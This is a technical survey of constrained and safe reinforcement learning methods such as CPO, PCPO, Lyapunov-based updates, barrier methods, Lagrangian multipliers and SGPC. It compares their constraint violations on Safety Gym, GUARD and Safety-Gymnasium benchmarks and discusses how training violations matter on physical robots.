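### Several objectives, and no known safe policy

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extends this approach to agents with several rewards, such as speed and energy efficiency. The designer sets a weight for each objective, and the method looks for the best safe compromise. It measures each objective against the highest value any safe policy can reach. The agent doesn't know these values, so it trains one additional policy per objective to estimate them. With high probability, every policy it runs, including the additional ones, meets the limit in expectation.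 A second version explores only once and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without further episodes.

The algorithm averages the occupancy measures of the policies the agent ran and derives the final policy from that average. This policy is also safe, and its loss shrinks as 1/√T. However, the algorithm as written uses occupancy measures under the true transition probabilities, which the agent can only estimate.

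Li and colleagues also cover the case where the designer has a safe policy but doesn't know its cost. The agent first repeats that policy until the measured slack is clearly positive. With five steps per episode, a slack of 1, a 10% chance of failure and a run of a million episodes, their bound on this phase is about 3,500 episodes, none of which breaks the limit. A slack of 0.1 raises the bound to 350,000.

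If the designer knows no safe policy, the exploration limit applies again. The agent may violate the constraint during an initial phase while it learns a safe policy, but with high probability every later policy is safe. For a problem as large as the one in the FlexDOME experiments, with a slack of 2.5, by the formula the initial phase would last about 200,000 episodes and the total violation would be at most one million, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is still a lot of unsafe behaviour, though far less than the FlexDOME theorem allows.

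All these methods that use a safe policy count visits to individual states and actions. Li and colleagues' method also solves several convex optimisation problems before each episode. This is practical for small finite problems, but not for a robot whose neural network policy receives continuous sensor readings.

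## Can every policy update be kept within the cost limit?

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) for neural network policies with continuous inputs. Before each update, CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the new policy's cost, and looks for an update whose predicted cost is within the limit. It calculates a new multiplier each time, so no accumulated penalty can lag behind the cost. In theory, one version of this update keeps every policy within the limit if the first policy is, but the version used in practice does not.

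### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π, compared with following π throughout. An exact identity links the two policies' costs:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where both the states and the actions come from π′. The agent has not yet run π′, so it doesn't know which states π′ will visit. CPO therefore takes the states from π and only the actions from π′.

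In the two-action example, this prediction is exact because an episode ends after one action. It can be wrong in the corridor with a hazard at its end, where the expected cost is the probability of entering times the probability of then walking to the end. If an update raises both probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, the predicted cost is 0.32 but the true cost is 0.36. The prediction is too low because it calculates the effect of the second increase as if the agent still entered the corridor with probability 0.4.

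Achiam and colleagues bound this error. Let ε_C be the largest size, over all states, of the average cost advantage under π′. Let D_TV(s) be half the total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. The two distributions over states differ in total by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D_TV, which gives

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + 2γε_C E[D_TV(s)]/(1 − γ)².

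The states in this formula come from π, so the agent can estimate the middle term from its own data. The last term accounts for the change in the states the agent visits.

### The theoretical update and the trust region

The average of D_TV is at most √(D_KL/2), where D_KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies. The theoretical update therefore requires

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + β√D_KL ≤ d,  with β = √2 γε_C/(1 − γ)².

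The left side is an upper bound on the new policy's cost, so every policy that satisfies this condition is within the limit. If the current policy is within the limit, the condition always has a solution, since the agent can leave the policy unchanged. A similar penalty on the reward side ensures that the return never falls.

The steps are very small, however. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, β is about 1,400. A policy that is 10 below its limit, and whose predicted cost stays the same, may then move by a divergence of at most 0.00005. CPO drops the β term and instead imposes a trust region, a bound on how far one update may move the policy:

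maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D_KL ≤ δ,

where A is the advantage for reward. This permits much larger steps, but the new policy may now exceed the limit. Its cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in their experiments, with cost limits from 0.1 to 10. With the same ε_C, their settings allow an excess of about 563. Reducing the excess from 140 to 1 by changing δ alone would require a trust region about 20,000 times smaller, although ε_C would probably shrink as well.

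The formula still explains why CPO's violations tend to be small. Small steps keep the prediction accurate, and the excess doesn't build up from one update to the next, because every prediction starts from the current policy's cost. In the two-action example with exact costs, a run that starts at p = 0.1 with δ = 0.01 reaches the limit of 0.5 in seven updates and stays there.

### The update for a neural network

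Even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO approximates it near the current parameters θ. It treats the return and the cost as linear, with gradients g and b, and the divergence as quadratic, with a matrix H of second derivatives. One round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate g, b, H and the excess c = J_C − d.
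2. Check whether any point in the trust region satisfies the linear cost constraint.
3. If one does, propose θ + sH⁻¹(g − λb). The multiplier λ and the step length s come from solving the approximate problem, for which Achiam and colleagues give a formula when there is one constraint.
4. If none does, propose the recovery step θ − √(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows.
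5. Shrink the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the original conditions. This is the line search.

CPO never inverts H, which would be far too large. It uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate the products with H⁻¹.

The line search corrects errors in the linear approximation. For example, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a step from p = 0.45 that would reach the limit of 0.5 under the linear approximation actually reaches 0.5003. But the line search can't detect a wrong cost estimate or a change in the states that the new policy will visit.

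Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin. They increased each step's cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, and they constrained this larger cost. The estimate also gives the agent early warning of hazards.

### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects green apples and avoids red bombs. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid:

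| Task | Cost limit | Steps per batch | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, point mass | 5 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Circle, ant | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Circle, humanoid | 10 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Gather, point mass | 0.1 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Gather, ant | 0.2 | 100,000 | 10 |

The primal-dual baseline used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so it differed mainly in its learned multiplier. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on all five tasks and tracked it almost exactly on both point-mass tasks. The baseline usually met the limit by the end of training but often corrected too little or too much on the way. On the Circle task with the ant, the baseline roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked.

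Starting the baseline's multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the cost limit but could greatly reduce its return. Fixed penalties were just as hard to set. In the Circle task with the ant, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn reward.

The comparison isolates the effect of the multiplier well, but it includes only two learning rates for the baseline and predates PID control of the multiplier. On every task except Gather with the point mass, the main plots show the true cost plus a safety margin. In a separate test on the true cost, the margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO nearly met the limit without the margin.

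### Violations that no multiplier causes

CPO removes the lag of a learned multiplier, but its policies can still exceed the limit, partly because of sampling error. Suppose the two-action policy is exactly at the limit, p = 0.5, and CPO measures its cost over 25 episodes. Half of all such batches average less than 0.5. If a batch averages 0.4, the policy appears to be below the limit, and CPO with δ = 0.01 raises p to 0.57. The original experiments used larger batches, but the 50,000-step humanoid batches each amount to only 50 full-length episodes.

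Errors in the gradient estimate can also make an update unsafe. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to reduce the weight of distant steps when estimating the cost advantage. Without this, they greatly overestimated the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that the CPO bound leaves out estimation error.

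Violations can also come from the starting policy, because neural networks usually start with random weights and nothing ensures that the resulting behaviour is within the limit. If the two-action agent starts at p = 0.9, the first batch breaks the limit before any update. With δ = 0.01, recovery then takes seven updates, and the policies over the limit have a total excess of about 1.6. A smaller trust region makes this worse, even though it tightens the worst-case bound. With δ = 0.0001, recovery takes 66 updates and the total excess is about 14.

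### Projection after a reward step

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The method, PCPO, first improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. It then moves to the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, measuring distance either between the parameters or by the divergence between the policies.

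PCPO doesn't need a safe starting policy or a separate recovery step, because its projection also works on policies far above the limit. Its worst-case bound is the same as CPO's when the current policy is within the limit, but grows with the excess when the policy is above it, since the projection may then have to move the policy a long way.

Long projections rely on a linear approximation outside the region where it is accurate. In the two-action example with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a projection from p = 0.9 should land at 0.5 but lands at about 0.1. The cost changes slowly with θ near p = 0.9 and faster as p falls toward 0.5, so the linear approximation makes the step much too long. Here the error only makes the policy too cautious, but with a differently shaped cost it could leave the policy above the limit.

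Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two simulated robot tasks and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. They report 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. PCPO's reward advantage did not hold in later tests in *CSPO*. On a running task with the ant, PCPO got a reward of 1,729 at a cost of 18.5, while CPO got 3,056 at a cost of 19.6.

### A cost allowance for every state

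CPO's prediction can fail because the new policy may visit different states. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, avoid this problem in principle by placing a condition on every state. A Lyapunov function L assigns each state x a cost budget. The budget at the start must be at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

C(x) + γE[L(x′)] ≤ L(x),

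where x′ is the next state. The immediate cost and the expected remaining budget must therefore fit within the current budget. Applying this inequality step by step shows that the expected cost of the whole episode is at most d.

The method needs a baseline policy π_B that already meets the limit. It sets the budget to the baseline's expected future cost plus an allowance of (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_B)) per step. With a limit of 25, a baseline cost of 15 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is 0.1. The new policy's average cost advantage may then be at most 0.1 in each state. By the exact identity above, its cost can rise by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, whichever states it visits. The new policy then becomes the next baseline.

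A continuous problem has infinitely many states, so Chow and colleagues approximate the conditions in two ways. The first averages them over sampled states and projects the policy's parameters onto the set that satisfies the averaged conditions. They show that this gives CPO's constraint without the line search, so it also loses the protection against a change of states. The second adds a final layer to the network that replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies a linear version of the condition for that state. Both can reuse data from earlier policies, which CPO can't.

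On simulated running, circling and gathering tasks, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the cost under a tuned primal-dual method kept fluctuating around it. When a robot had to reach goals in a building while limiting the total impact energy of its collisions, every method, including the Lyapunov ones, finished training above the limit of 100. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors and randomness, and suggest that the limit may have been too strict. They also ran a trained policy on a real robot, which drove 500 metres through an office and avoided furniture and people.

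### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier method changes the objective so that approaching the limit becomes increasingly unattractive:

maximise J(π) + (1/t) log(d − J_C(π)).

The logarithm falls without bound as the cost approaches d, so an exact optimiser that starts inside the limit never crosses it, but also stops short of it. In the two-action example, the best policy is p = 0.5 − 1/t, which is 0.4 for t = 10 and 0.49 for t = 100. A larger t sacrifices less reward but makes the objective change more abruptly near the limit. The logarithm is undefined at or above the limit, so the method can't start from an unsafe policy.

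*CSPO* describes two methods that use barriers. IPO adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective and must start from a policy that meets the cost limit. C-TRPO builds a barrier into its measure of distance between policies, so the trust region contains only safe policies. If the current policy is unsafe, C-TRPO switches to a recovery step.

| Method | Needed at the start | Response to an unsafe policy |
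|---|---|---|
| CPO, theoretical update | a policy within the limit | none |
| CPO, practical update | any policy | lowers cost alone if no nearby policy meets the limit |
| PCPO | any policy | projects after every reward step |
| Lyapunov methods | a baseline within the limit | update that lowers cost |
| IPO | a policy within the limit | none, the objective is undefined |
| C-TRPO | any policy | lowers cost alone until the policy is within the limit |

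### Returning to the limit faster

The method in *CSPO* makes no attempt to prevent every violation. It keeps the learned multiplier and adds a correction that acts only while the cost is above the limit. The policy trains as if the multiplier were

λ + αw(J_C − d)₊,  with w = 1/‖∇J_C‖².

Without w, this would be a quadratic penalty of the kind discussed earlier. The weight w accounts for how strongly the cost responds to a change in the parameters. If the cost gradient is twice as long, a step of the same length lowers the cost twice as much, so a shorter step is enough to return to the limit. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove. The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it does not change the solution of the constrained problem.

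*CSPO* compares the method with 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Each run had 500 rounds of 20,000 steps, and there were five runs per task. On the four navigation tasks, the returns and costs over the last 100 rounds were:

| Task | CSPO, return / cost | CPO | C-TRPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 23.79 / 23.7 | 22.58 / 26.9 | 19.34 / 24.8 | 23.35 / 27.5 |
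| Point robot, buttons | 10.15 / 24.4 | 7.02 / 25.0 | 6.50 / 28.9 | 7.92 / 28.6 |
| Car, goals | 27.11 / 24.0 | 26.67 / 27.4 | 23.07 / 28.3 | 27.41 / 27.1 |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.85 / 33.3 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 1.13 / 34.7 |

IPO finished above the cost limit on eight of the nine tasks, although an exact barrier would prevent this. CSPO met the limit on all nine but didn't always earn the most reward. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, it earned 2,008, while C-TRPO earned 2,749 at almost the same cost.

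CSPO also shortened violations. On the goal task with the point robot, it returned to the limit in an average of 3.1 rounds, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and had 66 violations, compared with 112. On the button task, it recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian but had more violations, 104 compared with 83. *CSPO* measures violation frequency only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out violations by the random starting policy. The method depends on an accurate cost gradient, which is hard to estimate when costs are rare.

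### Limits on bad episodes and single steps

All these methods limit the average cost, so a few episodes can still far exceed the limit. Tangri and Calliess instead limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d, for example to 2%.

Estimating such a small probability directly is difficult, because a batch of 100 episodes contains only about two that matter. Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with μ < d,

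P(cost ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²).

To bring the right side down to 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough. If costs are common, the estimate remains stable even for a very small probability, because every episode with any cost helps to estimate μ and σ.

Canary puts this condition into CPO's trust-region update. If no nearby policy satisfies it, Canary reduces the violation of the condition while keeping the predicted mean within the limit. If no nearby policy can keep even the mean within the limit, Canary lowers the mean first. Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound like CPO's, but it goes to infinity as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, and their experiments use undiscounted costs.

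They tested a 2% cap on three tasks with 30 runs each: an ant with a limited battery, a point robot with hazards, and an icy grid. In the table, CPO limits the share of episodes over the limit directly, and CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. The results come from the second half of training:

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within the 2% cap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
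| Ant | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Ant | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Ant | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Point robot | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Point robot | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Point robot | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Icy grid | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| Icy grid | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Of these three methods, Canary had the fewest episodes over the limit on every task, but also the lowest reward. On the ant task, its mean cost was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit, short of the required seven. If costs were normally distributed, the chance of exceeding the limit would then be about one in a billion, but the measured rate was 0.2%, so the large margin was useful. On the ant and point-robot tasks, no run satisfied Canary's condition on average over the second half of training, and the runs that met the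 2% cap did so because the condition is stricter than necessary.

Some harms, such as a car coming too close to a pedestrian, depend on a single step. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits the highest cost in an episode. It includes the highest cost so far in the state and counts only increases beyond it. Step costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5 become 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum of 5. The trust-region theory behind CPO also applies to this kind of sum.

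An earlier version of the method limited the average of this maximum, so rare but severe violations could still occur. The newer version requires the mean plus k times the variance to stay within the limit. The maximum then stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance under any policy. Zhao and colleagues report fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated robots. But the guarantee weakens when the maximum barely varies under some policy, because ψ is then close to zero. With ψ = 0.01, a probability of 98% requires k = 70, so a policy with a variance of 0.1 would have to keep its mean at least 7 units below the limit.

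## How much violation do the methods commit on benchmarks?

Papers that introduce a method usually test it on tasks and settings its inventors chose, so studies that run several methods under one protocol give a fairer comparison. These studies mostly find that a learned multiplier brings the final policy close to the constraint limit, but their results differ on which method is safest, and few measure how the agents behaved during training.

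### The 2019 Safety Gym comparison

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, partly to give researchers a standard way to compare how well agents respect safety constraints during training. Ray and colleagues used it to test five algorithms on 18 tasks, which combined three robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards. The algorithms were PPO and TRPO, which ignored cost, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which penalized cost with a learned multiplier, and CPO. Each algorithm ran three times per task, and the last three had a cost limit of 25.

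The table gives the averages over all 18 tasks as multiples of PPO's results:

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The last column counts all cost, including cost within the limit, so even a perfect method would score above zero. If PPO averaged a cost of 100 per episode, a run that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 would score 0.25.

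CPO's result contradicted the 2017 experiments, in which CPO had followed the limit more closely than a learned multiplier. CPO's first author, Joshua Achiam, also worked on the 2019 study, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the difference. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder. They also left out the learned hazard estimate that had given CPO a safety margin in most of the original experiments.

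The methods with learned multipliers lost a lot of reward, especially on Doggo, the four-legged robot. PPO-Lagrangian's return on Doggo was zero to three decimal places, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 5% of PPO's. CPO's return was 55% of PPO's, but it finished slightly further above the cost limit than PPO did. None of the methods trained Doggo to walk both usefully and safely, and a robot that barely moves can have a low cost without having learned much about safety.

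### A limit of zero in GUARD

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared seven constrained methods, all based on TRPO and using networks of the same size. Its robots include arms, a drone and a humanoid, and some of its hazards, called ghosts, move towards the robot.

GUARD sets the cost limit to zero. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so no policy can go below the limit, and Slater's condition fails. The multiplier therefore can never decrease, so it also can't cycle. The barrier in IPO, log(d − J_C), is undefined for every policy at this limit, so IPO's poor results in GUARD are weak evidence of how it performs at a limit that allows some cost.

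CPO, PCPO and the methods with learned multipliers all failed to eliminate violations. Zhao and colleagues compared families of methods on four tasks. Lagrangian methods, which they take to include IPO, had the lowest costs but sometimes earned much less reward. CPO and PCPO earned nearly as much reward as plain TRPO but were less safe than the Lagrangian methods, particularly on complex robots. This agrees with the 2019 results.

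The evidence on safety layers, which correct each action before the agent takes it, is less clear. They rank ahead of the other methods at reducing cost in one passage of the paper, but last in a later one. According to the later passage, they worked only on simple robots, because the cost of an action is harder to predict on complex ones.

GUARD also reports that most methods behaved more safely when ghosts replaced stationary hazards. But it divides each method's cost by TRPO's cost on the same task, and TRPO's cost rose considerably with ghosts. If TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 100 and another method's rises from 20 to 30, the other method's score improves from 0.4 to 0.3 even though its cost rose.

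### Learned multipliers and the best fixed one

Most recent comparisons use *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym. It adds robots, speed limits, camera input, multi-agent tasks and a library of 16 algorithms, which the paper evaluates in 54 environments. It also adjusts the point robot and the car to stop them from shaking, so scores from the two suites are not directly comparable.

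Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared a learned multiplier with a fixed one on this suite in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In the first version, from October 2025, they trained PPO on four tasks with the point robot, using 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ on each. They plotted final return and cost against λ. The best value of λ differed between tasks, and return dropped when λ was much higher than the best value.

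With a limit of 25, the basic multiplier update matched the return of the best fixed multiplier λ on two tasks and exceeded it on the other two. But the agent was less cautious during training, first pursuing reward and only later returning to the limit, whereas its return rose more gradually with the best fixed λ. Designers can't easily get this more gradual training by fixing λ, because finding the best value meant testing 25 settings per task, and the agents trained with low values were unsafe.

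The revised version, from March 2026, covers eight tasks and two limits per task, with ten runs of 35 million steps for each setting. These are the results for the four navigation tasks at the end of training:

| Task | Limit | Best fixed λ, return / cost | Basic update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
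| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

The basic update met the stricter limit on all four tasks but narrowly missed the looser one on three. PID control met the looser limit on three tasks but the stricter one only on the circle task. Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update is consistently better and that their ranking depends on the limit.

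The first version also measured the share of time steps on which training broke the limit of 25 after the cost first reached it. PID reduced this share from 44.7% to 17.3% on the circle task and from 20.8% to 2.2% on the push task. It made little difference on the button task, at 26.6% compared with 24.4%. On the goal task, the basic update broke the limit 47.3% of the time, and PID has no score because it never reached the limit. This measure leaves out the initial violation, so it excludes runs that are unsafe from start to finish.

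PID's failure on the goal task probably comes from its settings. Spoor and colleagues tested a single configuration, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. The smallest nonzero K_P in the original PID experiments was 0.25, so this controller had almost no damping. It also raised the multiplier λ very slowly. For a limit of 10, the best fixed multiplier on the goal task was 4.67. In the revised study λ started at 1, so the integral term had to add 3.67, which requires the cost to exceed the limit by a cumulative 36,700. With batches of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, so the cost would have to average 21 above the limit for the whole run to reach that total. The final cost was still 17.5 above the limit, so the penalty was probably still growing when training ended.

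The study is therefore weak evidence against PID control, but it shows that the gains need tuning. Stooke and colleagues had claimed that PID control is more robust to such settings.

### Reusing old experience

PPO, TRPO and CPO learn only from the newest batch of data. Ray and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that such methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Off-policy methods, such as SAC and TD3, reuse stored experience, so they can learn from fewer episodes. On the goal task with the point robot, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO for 35 million steps, while an off-policy study from 2026 used 3 million. If both runs had the same constraint cost per episode, the shorter one would accumulate less than a tenth of the total cost of the longer one.

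That study, by Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, adds a second penalty to off-policy training. At each policy update, the algorithm tries small random changes to the policy's action in each sampled state. A learned cost predictor helps it choose a nearby action with a smaller predicted excess, if there is one, and the update pulls the policy towards that action. The weight on this pull never decreases, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy leaves the predicted safe region again. The agent still takes its original action in the environment, so the method doesn't block unsafe actions during training.

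Liu and colleagues tested five running tasks with speed limits and three navigation tasks, with five runs each. After training, they ran 100 episodes with each policy. The baselines included CVPO, an earlier off-policy method that solves a convex trust-region problem for its updates. With a limit of 25, the average costs were:

| Method | Tasks above the limit | Highest average cost on any task |
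|---|---|---|
| SAC, basic multiplier | 4 of 8 | 195.3 |
| TD3, basic multiplier | 3 of 8 | 72.9 |
| SAC, PID | 3 of 8 | 34.1 |
| TD3, PID | 2 of 8 | 32.4 |
| CVPO | 1 of 8 | 25.1 |
| SAC, SGPC | 0 of 8 | 14.4 |
| TD3, SGPC | 0 of 8 | 15.6 |

SGPC also met limits of 15 and 5 on all four tasks where the team tried them. Sometimes it gave up reward by staying far below the limit. On the goal task with the car, SAC with SGPC earned a reward of 31.8 at a cost of 13.0, while SAC with PID earned 34.8 at a cost of 23.1, both within the limit. On the running task with the ant, SGPC earned more reward at a lower cost (2,886 at 7.0) than SAC with the basic multiplier (1,331 at 22.1).

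The method is more sensitive to its settings than the paper suggests. On the hopping robot, SAC with SGPC had an average cost of 4.0 when it compared 16 candidate actions, but 41.9 with 64, well above the limit. The main results use 16 candidates for running tasks and 64 for navigation. On the goal task with the point robot, 64 candidates gave a reward of 25.6, while the other three settings gave about 20 with a standard deviation of about 10. Four runs at 25 and one failed run at zero would produce those figures, so a single run may account for the difference.

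The SGPC tables cover only trained policies. The paper shows costs during training as curves averaged over the five runs. Two other comparisons from 2026, Zhang and colleagues' ADRC tests and the Structural Dual Adaptation tests, count violations throughout training.

### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Even with complete training data, which method counts as safest can depend on how one adds up the violations. The next table shows four invented learning curves, each with ten episodes and a cost limit of 25. For simplicity, each episode's cost equals its policy's average cost.

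| Method | Cost of each episode | Final cost | Mean cost | Unsafe episodes | Summed positive excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 80, 60, 40, 20, 15, 10, 10, 10, 10 | **10** | 35.5 | 40% | 180 |
| B | 0, 40, 0, 40, 0, 40, 0, 40, 0, 40 | 40 | **20** | 50% | 75 |
| C | 24, 24, 150, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24 | 36.6 | **10%** | 125 |
| D | 27 in every episode | 27 | 27 | 100% | **20** |

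Each method is best on one measure and worst on another. Method A has the safest final policy but the largest total excess over the limit. B has the lowest mean because its safe episodes offset its unsafe ones, but its last episode is unsafe. C exceeds the limit only once, but by more than any other method. D always exceeds it slightly.

Comparing only mean costs can miss how bad a method's worst episodes are. *Saute RL* (2022) reports training costs on a task where a car drives to goals. PID control had a lower mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (13.7 compared with 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 compared with 64). A third method, designed to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, had a mean of 1.0 and no cost at the 90th percentile, but its 99th percentile was 39.

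### Averaging over runs

Published learning curves usually show the average of several runs, which can hide oscillation. In the two-action example, p cycles between 0.25 and 0.75 without damping. If two runs are half a cycle apart, their average is always exactly 0.5. The averaged curve never exceeds the limit, although each run adds 0.125 to its strong violation in every cycle.

When n runs are at random points in their cycles, their average typically swings by 0.25/√n to either side of the limit, which is 0.11 for five runs and 0.08 for ten. The first overshoot tends to remain visible in the average because all runs start with the same multiplier and exceed the limit at about the same time. Noise later puts the runs out of phase, so their swings partly cancel. An averaged curve can therefore look as if a method overshoots once and then settles, even though every run keeps oscillating.

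A shaded band for the standard deviation doesn't show whether individual runs oscillate or stay steady. Plotting many runs at random points in the cycle gives a band of constant width, about 0.18 on either side of 0.5. The band would look the same if half the runs stayed at 0.32 and the other half at 0.68.

The remedy is to calculate each run's violation before averaging. The excess of an averaged curve is never larger than the average excess of the individual runs, so averaging first can only understate the strong violation. Smoothing a curve over time has the same effect. In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues smoothed their training curves and averaged them over six runs, so the curves probably understate the oscillation.

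### Simulated hazards, chosen limits and tuned baselines

The costs in these benchmarks measure harm only crudely. In the SGPC running tasks, every step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1, whether the robot is slightly over the limit or at twice the limit. A Safety Gym robot that enters a hazard area keeps collecting data. A real collision might end the run or damage the robot, and the cost totals don't measure how likely that is.

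The limit of 25 is a convention. Ray and colleagues used it in 2019, the example code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* sets the same value, and it is the default in the SGPC experiments. How strict it is varies by task. In the revised study by Spoor and colleagues, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 under the basic update cut the return on the goal task from 22.8 to 6.6 but made no clear difference on the circle task. A ranking of methods at one limit may not hold at another, so they recommend testing several limits.

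Tuning problems are the hardest to rule out. The SGPC baselines with a basic or PID multiplier ran with the default settings of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Its documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. High values can lower the reward, and low ones can lead to violations. Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and caution that the results may not be the best each one can achieve. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, despite considerable effort to tune PID control, so PID's advantage in the original experiments looks less general.

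Tuning a method well on a physical robot would also add violations that these comparisons don't count. A team that tries ten settings in a simulator can discard nine of them without any physical harm. On a robot, the agent would have to train under all ten, and the unsafe episodes in the nine discarded runs would physically happen too.

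## What do violations during training cost in safety-critical settings?

Benchmark scores weight every unit of cost equally. In practice, how serious a violation is depends on whether the agent acts in a simulator or in the real world, and on how quickly harm grows as the cost rises above the limit.

### From a simulator to a live system

In a simulator, a violation wastes only computation. An agent can crash a simulated car thousands of times, and each new episode starts with an intact one. On a live system, every intermediate policy controls real equipment, perhaps near people. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, on real ground. Standing up after a fall took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole training episode, and repeated falls could damage the motors.

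Violations have physical consequences once a policy from a simulator continues to learn after deployment. Chow and colleagues explain that their data for robot navigation was limited, so in practice intermediate policies run on the physical robot to collect more. A safe starting policy doesn't make this fine-tuning safe. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues warn in *Trial without Error* (2017) that reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour even into a policy that began by imitating a careful human.

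If fine-tuning resets the multiplier λ to zero, the run has to build up its net excess again, this time on the live system. Keeping the final λ from the simulator avoids this if the correct value is the same on the live system. If the correct value rises from 1 to 1.2, reaching it with a step size of 0.01 still requires a net excess of 20.

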